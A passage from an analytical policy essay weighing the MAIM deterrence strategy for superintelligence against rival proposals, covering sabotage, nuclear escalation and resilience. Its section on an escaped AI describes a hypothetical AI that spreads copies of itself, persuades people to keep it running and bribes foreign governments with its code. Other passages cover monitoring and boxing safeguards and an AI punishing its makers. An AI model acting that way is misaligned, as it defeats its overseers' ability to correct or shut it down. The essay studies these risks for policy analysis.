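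In the same reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. They present this as a danger of any AI race and say MAIM would reduce it. But MAIM does so by keeping sabotage available as an alternative to war, so the danger would return if a rival managed to protect its project.

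A victim might also strike back. Explaining the ladder in advance helps a victim that would otherwise mistake limited sabotage for the start of a war, but it does less to stop one that understands the attack and retaliates against the saboteur's own data centers. A reader commenting on Delaney's review of the debate over MAIM sees some reason for optimism because sabotage provides an outlet for anger. Officials who wanted a wider war would have to win the argument against colleagues who preferred to respond quietly with cyberattacks. That fits the exercises Abecassis described in his critique for MIRI, in which both sides kept sabotaging each other and kept developing AI. Such a conflict might stay limited for years without restoring restraint.

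If sabotage only delays the project, a government can repeat it or escalate. A reader of Hendrycks's announcement objected that cyberattacks cannot reliably disable anything for more than days or weeks, and that there are dozens of major data center campuses. If each attack stopped a project for three weeks, holding it back for a year would take about 17 successful attacks, and the project's engineers would learn something from each one.

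Delaney describes sabotage that could still be useful if it failed to stop a project. China might hide malicious code in American training runs, or merely claim to have done so. The United States might then finish a powerful AI but be afraid to trust it with military work. This could delay a strategic monopoly, but it would not prevent a loss of control, and real tampering could make one more likely.

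### Above the top rung

On the highest rung, "under dire circumstances", states may threaten assets unrelated to AI or climb "existing escalation ladders", meaning those of conventional and nuclear conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues also note that MAIM adds a second shared vulnerability to MAD rather than displacing it. Nuclear deterrence therefore seems to be the last backstop, although they do not set it out as a plan.

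Delaney's list of possible Chinese actions includes examples of what this rung might contain. He ranks tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure above conventional missile strikes, and nuclear explosions high over the United States above both. Those explosions would damage electronics and power grids across the country, and he estimates that they could set AI development back by years. He thinks China would be much less likely to take these nuclear steps than to use cyberattacks. A nuclear power may therefore be able to stop a project when everything else has failed, but doing so would cause much of the harm that deterrence is supposed to prevent and would invite a nuclear reply.

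At this point the paper's remaining measures are meant to limit the damage. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that nuclear powers at first aimed their weapons at each other's cities and later at military bases. He wants data centers to be similarly separated from cities, so that mutual assured AI malfunction does not become "mutually assured human destruction". Superintelligence Strategy adds that information from AI inspections could help confine a conflict to AI programs. An attacker that knew which site was running a recursion could spare the rest. Building data centers in remote places such as deserts would give more lasting protection, however, because inspectors might have to leave when the fighting began.

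The paper's most detailed account of escalation is a diagram of what might happen if the United States began a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. The first branch is whether China maims the project. If it does not, the outcome depends on which country pulls ahead, whether that country controls its recursion, and whether it creates a superweapon, a weapon that could overcome nuclear deterrence. The paths end in one country crushing the other, in escalation, or in omnicide, the killing of everyone. According to the caption, extreme escalation is the typical outcome and omnicide is the worst foreseeable one.

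Escalation can follow even if nobody attacks. In an example from Superintelligence Strategy, the United States outpaces China and keeps control of its intelligence recursion, but gains neither superintelligence nor a superweapon. The balance of power barely changes, yet China still condemns the attempt as a severe escalation.

The diagram is a reasonably good argument against starting such a project, though it gives no probabilities. It is much less useful to a government whose rival has started one anyway. The branch where China sabotages the project ends at escalation, with no further branches for whether the project recovers, the United States retaliates, or the two countries begin to negotiate.

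### A recursion already under way

Espionage and inspections are meant to keep a recursion from going unnoticed. A rival that discovers one late can still use the escalation ladder, but has less time to do so. *Superintelligence Strategy* does not say whether the rival should then skip the lower rungs.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that China or the United States would go to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that seemed harmless. But they think either might risk nuclear war if the other's AIs were evidently in an intelligence explosion. Leaders might therefore become willing to use the harshest measures only when they had very little time to choose among them.

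Hendrycks gave Frazier and colleagues a similar scenario. Officials in the White House Situation Room learn from the CIA that China has a big new AI project. They ask how far along American companies are, and nobody knows, because the government has stopped requiring companies to report. Hendrycks recommends that companies tell Washington whatever they tell foreign governments. This would take little effort and would help officials judge how far behind the United States was, but they would still have to decide what to do about the Chinese project.

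Hendrycks and colleagues call a near-term recursion "ill-advised", but they describe safeguards for a supervised one, such as training for honesty, monitoring and "boxing" (cutting the AIs off from outside networks). These safeguards could also reduce the danger if a developer went ahead anyway. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect them to make a recursion safe, and write that losing control would be "highly likely and the default".

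Only the state running the recursion can install these safeguards. If deterrence has failed, that state has ignored its rivals' threats and perhaps survived several attacks. Hendrycks wrote in his announcement that any recursion should take place with extensive preparation, "not under extreme competitive pressure that induces a high risk tolerance". A developer expecting a missile attack soon would be under such pressure.

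Boxing also conflicts with MAIM, because it disconnects the project from networks that foreign hackers would use to watch or disable it. Hackers who did get inside might damage the monitoring along with the research. The developer could then restart from an older copy and drop some checks to make up for lost time, and the sabotage would then have made the recursion slower but more dangerous. A saboteur could reduce this risk by attacking the power supply and leaving the monitoring software alone, but *Superintelligence Strategy* gives no such guidance.

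Once an AI has escaped, bombing the data center where it began may achieve little. Rendall and colleagues argue that people could stop a hostile AI only before it became superintelligent, since afterward it could spread copies of itself or persuade people to keep it running. They quote the researcher Lukas Gloor, who suggested that it might send its source code and engineering instructions to foreign governments that had little to lose, and promise to help them dominate the world. MAIM assumes that every state would have a reason to stop a runaway AI, but in Gloor's example a state might be tempted to shelter it.

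"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes countering smuggling with chips that need regular cryptographic signatures. These chips might also help if an AI escapes, by depriving it of computing power, although this use is an inference. Most of the world's AI chips would need to have the feature before the escape, and an AI good at hacking might find a way around it.

### If one state gets there first

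Superintelligence Strategy offers no advice on what rivals should do if a state has built superintelligence but not yet achieved a strategic monopoly. There could be such a gap, because the leading state would still have to develop and deploy its weapons, and the paper's outcome diagram allows for it by including a controlled recursion that produces no superweapon. Rivals would still have their nuclear missiles during this period. A state facing an actual monopoly would by definition have no effective military response, so it may be unfair to expect the paper to propose one.

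Nuclear deterrence would probably weaken during that period. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how valuable the prize must be to justify a nuclear first strike. Let π be the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, *D* the damage the attacker suffers if it does not, and *I* the cost of mounting the attack. The strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds

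*V* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π.

With invented values of 1,000 for *D* and 10 for *I*, the prize must be worth more than 100,000 to justify a strike with a 1% chance of success. At a 50% chance the threshold is 1,020, about 99% lower, and at 90% it is about 122. An AI could therefore remove most of the protection that nuclear weapons provide without finding every submarine.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* treats an AGI race as worse than a nuclear standoff. In its model, a leader that keeps control of AGI dominates the follower completely, so the follower has no second strike. If the leader fails to control its AI, the follower also suffers the full harm. The leader's complete dominance depends on an assumption that Fearon, for one, disputes about what AGI would make possible.

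A threatened state could try to repair its nuclear deterrent, but that takes a long time. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that construction of the first Columbia-class submarine, the next American nuclear-missile submarine, formally began in 2020 and is due to finish in 2031. If AI made research ten times as fast, scientists would do 110 years' worth of research at the old pace in those eleven years. Quicker repairs might be possible, such as changing patrol routes or how submarines communicate, but their designers would have to anticipate detection methods that did not yet exist.

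The outlook for other states is better if the leader gains a large advantage without a monopoly. In a separate analysis, RAND argues that even modest advantages in resilience could allow countries that lose the sprint to advanced AI to pull ahead later. Preparing to absorb AI accidents and attacks could therefore help a state recover from coming second. Superintelligence Strategy makes little use of this possibility, because its argument for sabotage depends on the fear that second place may be permanent.

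### Cheap and scattered AI

"Superintelligence Strategy" briefly considers a time when sabotage may have no clear target. It says AI inspections could help "in the far future", when AI development is less centralized or needs less computing power.

That future may be fairly close. The reader who commented on Delaney's review estimates that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $4 million in five years. A state could hide such a run much more easily than one that needs a giant data center. The reader thinks China might discover a secret American project when it was half finished, give up on sabotage, and start racing instead.

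Falling costs would weaken MAIM more as a safeguard against loss of control than as a safeguard against a strategic monopoly. A monopoly depends on being far ahead, and a state with giant data centers would benefit from the same improvements as a small hidden project, so rivals could still concentrate on the largest sites. Loss of control depends on what an AI can do, regardless of who built it or how little it cost. If a $4 million project could run a dangerous recursion, sabotaging the largest sites would not be enough. Many private groups could also afford such a project, and the problem would become one of nonproliferation rather than deterrence.

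The same reader describes a second way for MAIM to collapse, in which AI coding agents prove a laboratory's software secure and replace the employees whom spies might recruit. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly write that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would depend solely on the threat of missiles, "a dangerously unstable situation". Superintelligence Strategy proposes to prevent this with an agreement not to harden projects, but it has no separate plan for what to do if ordinary security improvements have already hardened them.

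### A single point of failure?

A chart in *Superintelligence Strategy* that matches dangers with remedies lists MAIM as the only remedy for superweapons and for loss of control of a recursion. On that assignment, MAIM is what engineers call a single point of failure, a component whose breakdown brings down the whole system. For terrorism, the paper says that "several lines of defense are necessary" and recommends securing chips, model weights and the AI systems themselves. A terrorist who stole a model's weights, for example, would still need the chips to run it.

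The plan is slightly less fragile than the chart makes it look. The safeguards for a recursion are a second defense against losing control, although they depend on a state that has already shown it is willing to take risks. MAD is a second defense against superweapons until somebody builds one that defeats it.

MAIM also includes several kinds of attack, and a project that survives malicious software may not survive a missile. These attacks provide real backup only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose a state has three kinds of attack and each fails half the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail only 12.5% of the time. Now suppose there is also a 20% chance that the project is so well hidden that no attack can reach it. The chance of complete failure becomes

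20% + 80% × 12.5% = 30%.

A fourth, equally reliable kind of attack would lower this only to 25%, and no number of further attacks could bring it below 20%. Fear of nuclear retaliation could have the same effect as hiding, because it might discourage a government from using any of the more powerful attacks.

The strategy therefore relies almost entirely on MAIM to prevent a strategic monopoly. It relies on MAIM less to prevent loss of control, because even a racing state has a selfish reason to install some safeguards. Frelinger and Mueller start from the opposite concern, avoiding disaster whatever course AGI takes.

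In March 2025, Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that he would put the chance of AI ending in catastrophe at about 50%, down from about 80% some years earlier, and said it was nice that there was now more of a strategy. With a risk that high, a government would want to know what to do if things go wrong.

### What delay is worth

In Hendrycks and Khoja's proposal, MAIM has to hold for only some years, whereas nuclear deterrence has no planned end. Rendall and colleagues call the failure of nuclear deterrence in the long run a statistical near-certainty, and worry that its success so far has made people complacent. If a standoff had a 2% chance of failing in any year, its chance of failing would be about 10% over five years, 33% over 20 years and 87% over a century. A deterrence arrangement can therefore be less reliable if it really is temporary.

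Delaney suggests a way to judge whether the delay justifies the danger, by comparing three outcomes:

- MAIM escalates to nuclear war.
- MAIM works, and the two countries slow down together. The value of this outcome is the chance of solving alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend) with the extra time, multiplied by the value of a future that the two countries share.
- China does not sabotage, and the United States races. The value is the chance of solving alignment without the extra time, multiplied by the value of a future that the United States dominates.

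Suppose an American official values a shared future at 80, a future dominated by the United States at 100, and nuclear war or failed alignment at 0. If extra time raises the chance of solving alignment from 50% to 80%, MAIM is worth 64 if it avoids nuclear war, and racing is worth 50. The official should prefer MAIM as long as its chance of ending in nuclear war is below about 22%. If the extra time raises the chance of solving alignment only to 60%, MAIM is worth at most 48, which is less than racing, so the official should not accept any added risk of war for it.

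Delay can therefore be quite valuable even if the standoff eventually fails. Its value depends on what researchers and diplomats achieve in the meantime. A way to halt escalation would make delay safer to pursue.

### What nuclear planners prepared

MAD never included a good plan for what to do if deterrence failed either. The American war plan that took effect in 1961 was essentially one enormous nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, China and their allies. A president who had failed to deter a war could have done little except carry it out or do nothing.

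Planners spent the following decades trying to give presidents more options. In 1962 the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, proposed aiming at military forces and sparing cities, hoping the Soviet Union would do the same. This was a form of damage limitation, which also included shelters and missile defenses. The hotline between Washington and Moscow followed in 1963, after slow communications had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. In 1974 President Nixon ordered planners to prepare limited nuclear options, so that the United States could try to end a war early and with as little violence as possible, which strategists call war termination.

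Nobody knows whether these preparations would have worked. The strategist Desmond Ball argued in 1981 that command systems were too vulnerable for leaders to keep a nuclear war under control for long. Rendall and colleagues also consider the procedures imperfect, but point out that states still have no equivalent procedures for AI more advanced than people.

MAIM has partial counterparts to most of them. Its escalation ladder gives a government more small steps than the 1961 war plan did, and placing data centers in remote areas is a kind of damage limitation. The channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 could become something like a hotline. Delaney recommends that governments prepare contingency war plans for MAIM, so that leaders who suddenly decide to halt a rival's project have better options.

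Superintelligence Strategy does not describe how a sabotage campaign would end, although its peacetime measures suggest possible terms. The victim could halt its intelligence recursion and admit inspectors, and the saboteur could stop attacking and accept the same limits. Delaney thinks that if China were frightened enough to sabotage American AI, it would probably agree to restrain its own. He expects that the United States would escalate if China kept racing during the attacks.

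Governments would need to work out such terms before a crisis, because inspectors and joint off-switches take time to arrange and each side would suspect the other of using a ceasefire to catch up. The terms would also have to cover any copies of model weights that the victim hid before the attacks. Inspectors can count chips but would have no reliable way to count those copies.

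## What do critics propose instead, and what does each offer if restraint fails?

### Red lines around chips

In his critique for MIRI, Abecassis suggests moving the red line back from AI research to the hardware it needs. A chip factory is harder to hide than a stolen or copied model. A state would cross the line by making advanced chips or by assembling data centers with the computing power that frontier AI requires. MAIM tries to deter dangerous steps during the development of advanced AI, whereas Abecassis wants to prevent that development altogether.

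A red line on hardware meets his conditions for deterrence better than one on recursion. No state can run a recursion without many chips, and satellites can detect a factory or a large data center. A limit on the number of chips at one site is also easy to state.

This proposal mainly adds to MAIM by giving rivals more time after a failed attack. If a state ignored the line and started building a forbidden chip plant, construction would take years and depend on machines that few companies can supply. Rivals would therefore have time to protest, cut off supplies and try sabotage more than once. Copies of the model weights would be of little use to a state without chips to run them.

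Abecassis accepts that the proposal would delay some of AI's benefits. Chips that could run an intelligence recursion also run hospital software, and a rule applied at the factory cannot restrict one use without restricting the other.

The limit may also come too late. By Cottier and Bye's estimates, the largest data center already has the computing power of more than a million H100 chips. Any limit below that would require its owner to shut down machines already running. Schelling called such a demand compellence and thought it was usually harder than deterrence, because the other side has to back down in public rather than quietly hold off.

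A fixed limit would also weaken with time. A reader of Delaney's review estimated that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If the computing power needed fell as fast, a limit of one million H100s would have to shrink to about 12,000 after four years to stay as strict. The two governments would also want different rules. A freeze on chipmaking would preserve the American advantage, while a limit on the size of data centers would mostly bind the United States. Abecassis suggests studying how to combine threats with inducements, such as a promised share of AI's benefits. A bargain this uneven would probably need such inducements.

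### Resilient Equilibrium

Mazarr would give up the threat of sabotage. Early in 2026 he proposed a strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium, in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. Washington could make its promise official doctrine. Mazarr admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough, but he thinks they could build on the promises by, for example, working together against terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons. He also wants the United States to use new AI abilities with restraint, so that other countries do not expect it to subjugate them.

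The two governments at least have somewhere to discuss such a promise. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) found that prospects for AI diplomacy had improved since May, when the two leaders met in Beijing and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. But the leaders made no such promise at their September summit.

Mazarr also calls for better intelligence. Agencies would follow foreign AI programs, look for signs of misuse and loss of control, and trace attacks to their source. He expects this work to become more important than reporting on foreign armed forces. The United States would keep investing in AI to avoid falling decisively behind, partly because a country that feels secure has less reason to act desperately.

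Mazarr's proposal centers on resilience. For the AI industry, this means hiding, dispersing and hardening facilities, defending them actively, and keeping spare capacity. For the rest of society, it means much stronger cybersecurity, protected infrastructure, public training, and plans for running essential services when some systems are down. Mazarr thinks AI will progress gradually, so he expects a series of separate dangers more than a single decisive defeat. His examples include a new pathogen, an AI-assisted attack on infrastructure, and a model that causes harm on its own. Bombing a rival's data centers would not help with most of these dangers.

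Resilient Equilibrium offers no way to stop a state that races. Racing would hardly count as a violation, since both states would go on developing AI. The other state would rely on being close behind, hard to disable and able to retaliate in many ways. That would protect it well if Fearon is right that AGI cannot free a great power from the fear of nuclear retaliation. It would protect much less well against loss of control, because backup systems can help a state through a limited accident but probably not through the escape of a superintelligence.

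The bargain also suits the United States better than it suits China. The United States can stay level by spending money, while China has far fewer chips and may fall behind whatever it does. By promising not to attack, China would give up one of its few ways to slow the United States, while the United States would give up little.

### AGI Rideout

In nuclear planning, a country that rides out an attack absorbs it and can still respond. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) apply this idea to AI in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*. They want the United States to avoid a strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, and to keep as many options as possible afterward. They are not trying to win the race to AGI or to slow it.

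They recommend making the AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, which may change quickly. An anonymous blog review, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), lists the measures in more detail:

- Harden AI facilities, disperse them and build in spare capacity.
- Protect the people who work on AI.
- Create a Strategic AI Response Agency.
- Create a National Intelligence Center for AI, to monitor rivals' development, identify destabilizing uses and anticipate military threats.
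- Coordinate the work through the Strategic Capabilities Office, a Pentagon unit that looks for new ways to use existing weapons.

According to the review, Frelinger and Mueller expect the new bodies to speed up work on countermeasures. They also object that an American sprint to AGI assumes the United States will get there first, the benefits will come quickly and last, rivals will not attack in the meantime, and society will cope. Each assumption may be plausible, but a plan that needs all of them is fragile. Five independent assumptions, each 80% likely, would all hold only about 33% of the time.

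Rideout is meant for a world where restraint has already failed. If a rival raced, the United States would keep developing its own AI, watch for new weapons and prepare defenses against them. If the rival attacked American data centers, enough of them would survive for that work to continue.

Frelinger and Mueller's plan relies on an intelligence center to spot dangerous AI applications in time, although they doubt that a state can tell when its rival is close to AGI. These positions conflict less than the review suggests, because many weapons need factories, tests and exercises that spies can see, while a training run looks much like any other. Mistakes also do less harm when the response is a defense rather than sabotage, so an alarm that is only 16% likely to be true, like the one in the earlier example, may be a good reason to start work on a defense. Cyberweapons are harder to spot,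 since their first visible sign may be the damage they do.

The review also casts doubt on Frelinger and Mueller's claim that Rideout would be cheap, and on the idea that new agencies would act faster than existing ones. Its strongest objection is that an AI able to improve itself rapidly might put its owner so far ahead that riding out the transition would only postpone defeat.

Rideout also does little to make loss of control less likely, because it does not limit the pace of AI development. If an AI did escape, defenses against a rival's cyberweapons might also work against it for a while.

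### Harden, conceal and retaliate

Mueller's earlier paper, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, sorted ways to avert an attack on an AGI project into protection, threats of retaliation, and inducements such as transparency or shared technology. Rideout relies mostly on protection. Wildeford and Delaney describe a harsher option that combines protection with threats. The United States would harden its AI projects, conceal how advanced they were, and commit in advance to massive retaliation for any maiming attack.

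They call this risky and do not endorse it. But they say it would keep a decisive American victory possible and isn't obviously more dangerous than MAIM without well-coordinated red lines and escalation ladders.

Under this plan, a country is free to race, and if a rival races too, it tries to reach superintelligence first. If it falls behind, the plan offers no further protection. China could also copy the plan, and Washington would then face a hidden, fortified project that it could not sabotage without risking a much larger war. The plan deals worst with loss of control, because outsiders would have trouble seeing that a project was going wrong and would be afraid to interfere if they did.

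Concealment also makes the threat of retaliation harder to manage, because a rival cannot avoid a target without knowing where it is. For example, if China attacked an American power station during a crisis over Taiwan, and the station turned out to supply a secret AI project, Washington would have to decide whether its promise of massive retaliation applied.

### Punishing whoever cheats

A state that already has superintelligence may be impossible to punish. *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) proposes making the superintelligence itself the enforcer in that situation.

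Manheim proposes that countries and companies publicly agree that anyone who gains an advantage by breaking accepted rules on AI development should lose more than they gained. He reasons that a superintelligence which broadly shared human values would understand treachery. It would probably know about the agreement from its training data, and it could refuse to reward the people who had cheated to build it, or punish them. A government thinking of cheating would therefore have to worry about what its own AI would do afterward. The agreement would strengthen whatever rules states and companies had accepted, rather than set its own, and it would not require new inspectors, new weapons or every country's signature.

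A game-theory model from RAND helps show why the punishment should exceed the gain. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) imagine two countries that each choose between normal and accelerated development, knowing that exactly one of them will reach AGI first. They find that countries are generally more likely to accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk of hurrying.

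Suppose coming first is worth 100 and coming second is worth 20. Two countries that both hold back have equal chances of coming first, but a country that secretly accelerates raises its chance to 80%. Ignoring the risks of hurrying, cheating gains it 30% of 80, or 24. Now suppose the country thinks that, if it wins, its AI will impose a penalty *F* with probability *a*. Cheating no longer pays if

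0.8 × *a* × *F* > 24, or *a* × *F* > 30.

A penalty of 80 would cancel the whole advantage of coming first over coming second, but it deters the country only if *a*, the chance it gives to its AI enforcing the agreement, is above 37.5%. If the country puts that chance at just 10%, the penalty has to exceed 300. A severe penalty can make up for doubtful enforcement, but only if the country thinks enforcement is possible.

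Manheim accepts that an AI might obey its makers and disregard earlier promises. He thinks building one would be disastrous for the makers too, because they could not trust it. Many governments would disagree, since an AI that followed orders and ignored foreign agreements is roughly what a defense ministry would want. Even Hendrycks and colleagues want developers to train AIs to defer to people. If restraint fails, the proposal leaves the countries that kept their promises depending on a rival's AI to treat them fairly. Manheim claims only that it would shift incentives at least marginally.

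Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, propose a penalty that people could impose sooner. Leading states and companies would form an "AI cartel" with common standards that make military AI recognizable, such as watermarks or separate hardware. Companies would join to win government business and avoid exclusion from profitable markets. That might persuade companies to comply, but lost sales would do little to deter a government that expected to dominate the world.

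### Exposed or protected?

MAIM depends on AI projects remaining vulnerable to sabotage, but Mazarr, Frelinger and Mueller want to protect them. They think leaving the projects vulnerable makes war more likely, while Superintelligence Strategy argues that protecting them does.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that superintelligence would frighten rival governments under any policy. A government that can see into a project and disrupt it by mild means has an option short of war. If the project is hidden and fortified, the government has to guess how far along it is, and only the most violent attacks are still likely to work. They warn that an opaque, heavily hardened race would bring "panic and uncontrolled escalation". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who do not advocate MAIM, also expect danger if missiles are the only threat left.

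Mazarr wants something for AI comparable to the assured retaliation that kept the nuclear peace. He argues that if a rival can disable a project, the rival is tempted to strike first, and the project's owner has to consider that possibility in every crisis. If a first strike would accomplish little, neither government needs to hurry.

The comparison is only partly right. Cold War strategists generally thought that protecting retaliatory missiles was stabilizing. They worried more about defenses for cities, which the ABM Treaty restricted. If superintelligence can disarm a nuclear power, a frontier data center is closer to a first-strike weapon, and protecting it will alarm other countries. Otherwise, it is closer to an ordinary factory, which a country can protect without threatening anyone.

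Hendrycks and Khoja's case is strongest against the plan to harden, conceal and retaliate. It is weaker against Resilient Equilibrium, because a government can harden a project without hiding it, for example by burying a data center and still letting inspectors in. But Mazarr undermines this answer by recommending concealment along with transparency, and a rival is likely to judge his proposal by the concealment. Even with inspectors inside, a buried data center would not satisfy a government that feared a rapid recursion, because that government could observe the project but not stop it.

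### How fast a lead turns into power

The choice between exposure and protection therefore depends on how quickly a lead in AI could become decisive military power.

| Time from a lead to decisive power | If projects stay exposed | If projects are protected |
|---|---|---|
| Many years | States risk war over a danger they could have countered | Defenses can be ready in time |
| Months to a few years | Rivals may have time to find and disable the project | Defenses may come too late |
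| Days or weeks | Rivals may find out too late | Defenses almost certainly come too late |

Delaney also argues, in his review for IAPS, that China may be blindsided if AI takes off too fast, and that the United States may never gain a decisive advantage if it takes off too slowly. MAIM is most useful between these extremes, where Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to fall. Mazarr expects a slow takeoff, and Frelinger and Mueller are in effect preparing for one. The only good plan anyone has for the fastest takeoff is to stop well before it, which is an argument for Abecassis's earlier red lines.

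But fast research does not always bring power quickly. Suppose an AI designs a new weapon in one month, and its owner needs three more years to build enough of them. A rival that notices after a year of construction and takes 18 months to field a defense is ready six months early. The rival would have been no better off if the design had taken a year, because it starts on its defense only when it sees the construction. But if the weapon is software that works as soon as it is written, the same rival is at least 18 months late. Rideout could therefore work even in a very fast recursion if the decisive weapons needed factories, and might fail in a fairly slow one if they did not.

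The evidence from 2026 does not settle the question, but it supports Mazarr's position less well than the evidence he had when he wrote. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. At that pace, a leader could gain a year's worth of work on a rival for every year the rival stayed at the old pace, so a six-month lead would grow to 18 months after one year. The rival could probably still catch up by copying and stealing. At the tenfold pace in *Superintelligence Strategy*, the lead would grow by nine years in a year, and copying might not be enough.

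### What could go together with MAIM

Earlier red lines fit most easily with Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, because they keep the threat of sabotage and change only what triggers it. Hendrycks and Khoja are already open to them. States could start with a red line at recursion and add a limit on hardware later, although each year of delay would leave more chips to remove.

Manheim's agreement would not interfere with MAIM either, and it would apply in the one situation where sabotage can no longer be used. Better intelligence would help under any of these plans.

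Most of the societal resilience Mazarr proposes would also be compatible with MAIM. Hospitals that can work without their computers, well-defended water systems and a public trained for emergencies would not make an AI project harder to sabotage, and they would limit the harm if an AI escaped or if attacks on data centers grew into a wider conflict. Protecting the power grid is an exception, because it would also protect AI projects unless their data centers had their own supply.

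Frelinger and Mueller's countermeasures would fill a larger gap, since *Superintelligence Strategy* does not say how states should protect themselves once a rival is far ahead. Better-hidden submarines and more secure nuclear command systems could keep retaliation possible for longer. They might also calm a standoff, because a government that expects to survive a rival's success has less reason to strike beforehand. Some countermeasures would have the opposite effect, because a missile defense improved to stop AI-designed weapons could also stop a rival's retaliation.

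A general promise never to attack AI projects would rule out MAIM, and so would massive retaliation against sabotage. But MAIM would be compatible with a narrower promise by the two governments to leave ordinary AI development alone and reserve sabotage for a recursion. Deterrence requires some assurance of this kind, so Mazarr's idea could make MAIM's threats more effective.

Protecting the AI projects themselves from attack is the hardest proposal to combine with the threat of sabotage. If governments protected the data centers that serve hospitals and businesses but left research centers exposed, the protected data centers could still run an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI. Rivals would need inspectors there too, and would still have no mild way to respond if the inspectors found a recursion.

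A government also cannot wait to start hardening until MAIM has failed. It would have to begin the work years earlier, while the standoff still held, and by the logic of MAIM its rivals would then have reason to attack before it was finished.
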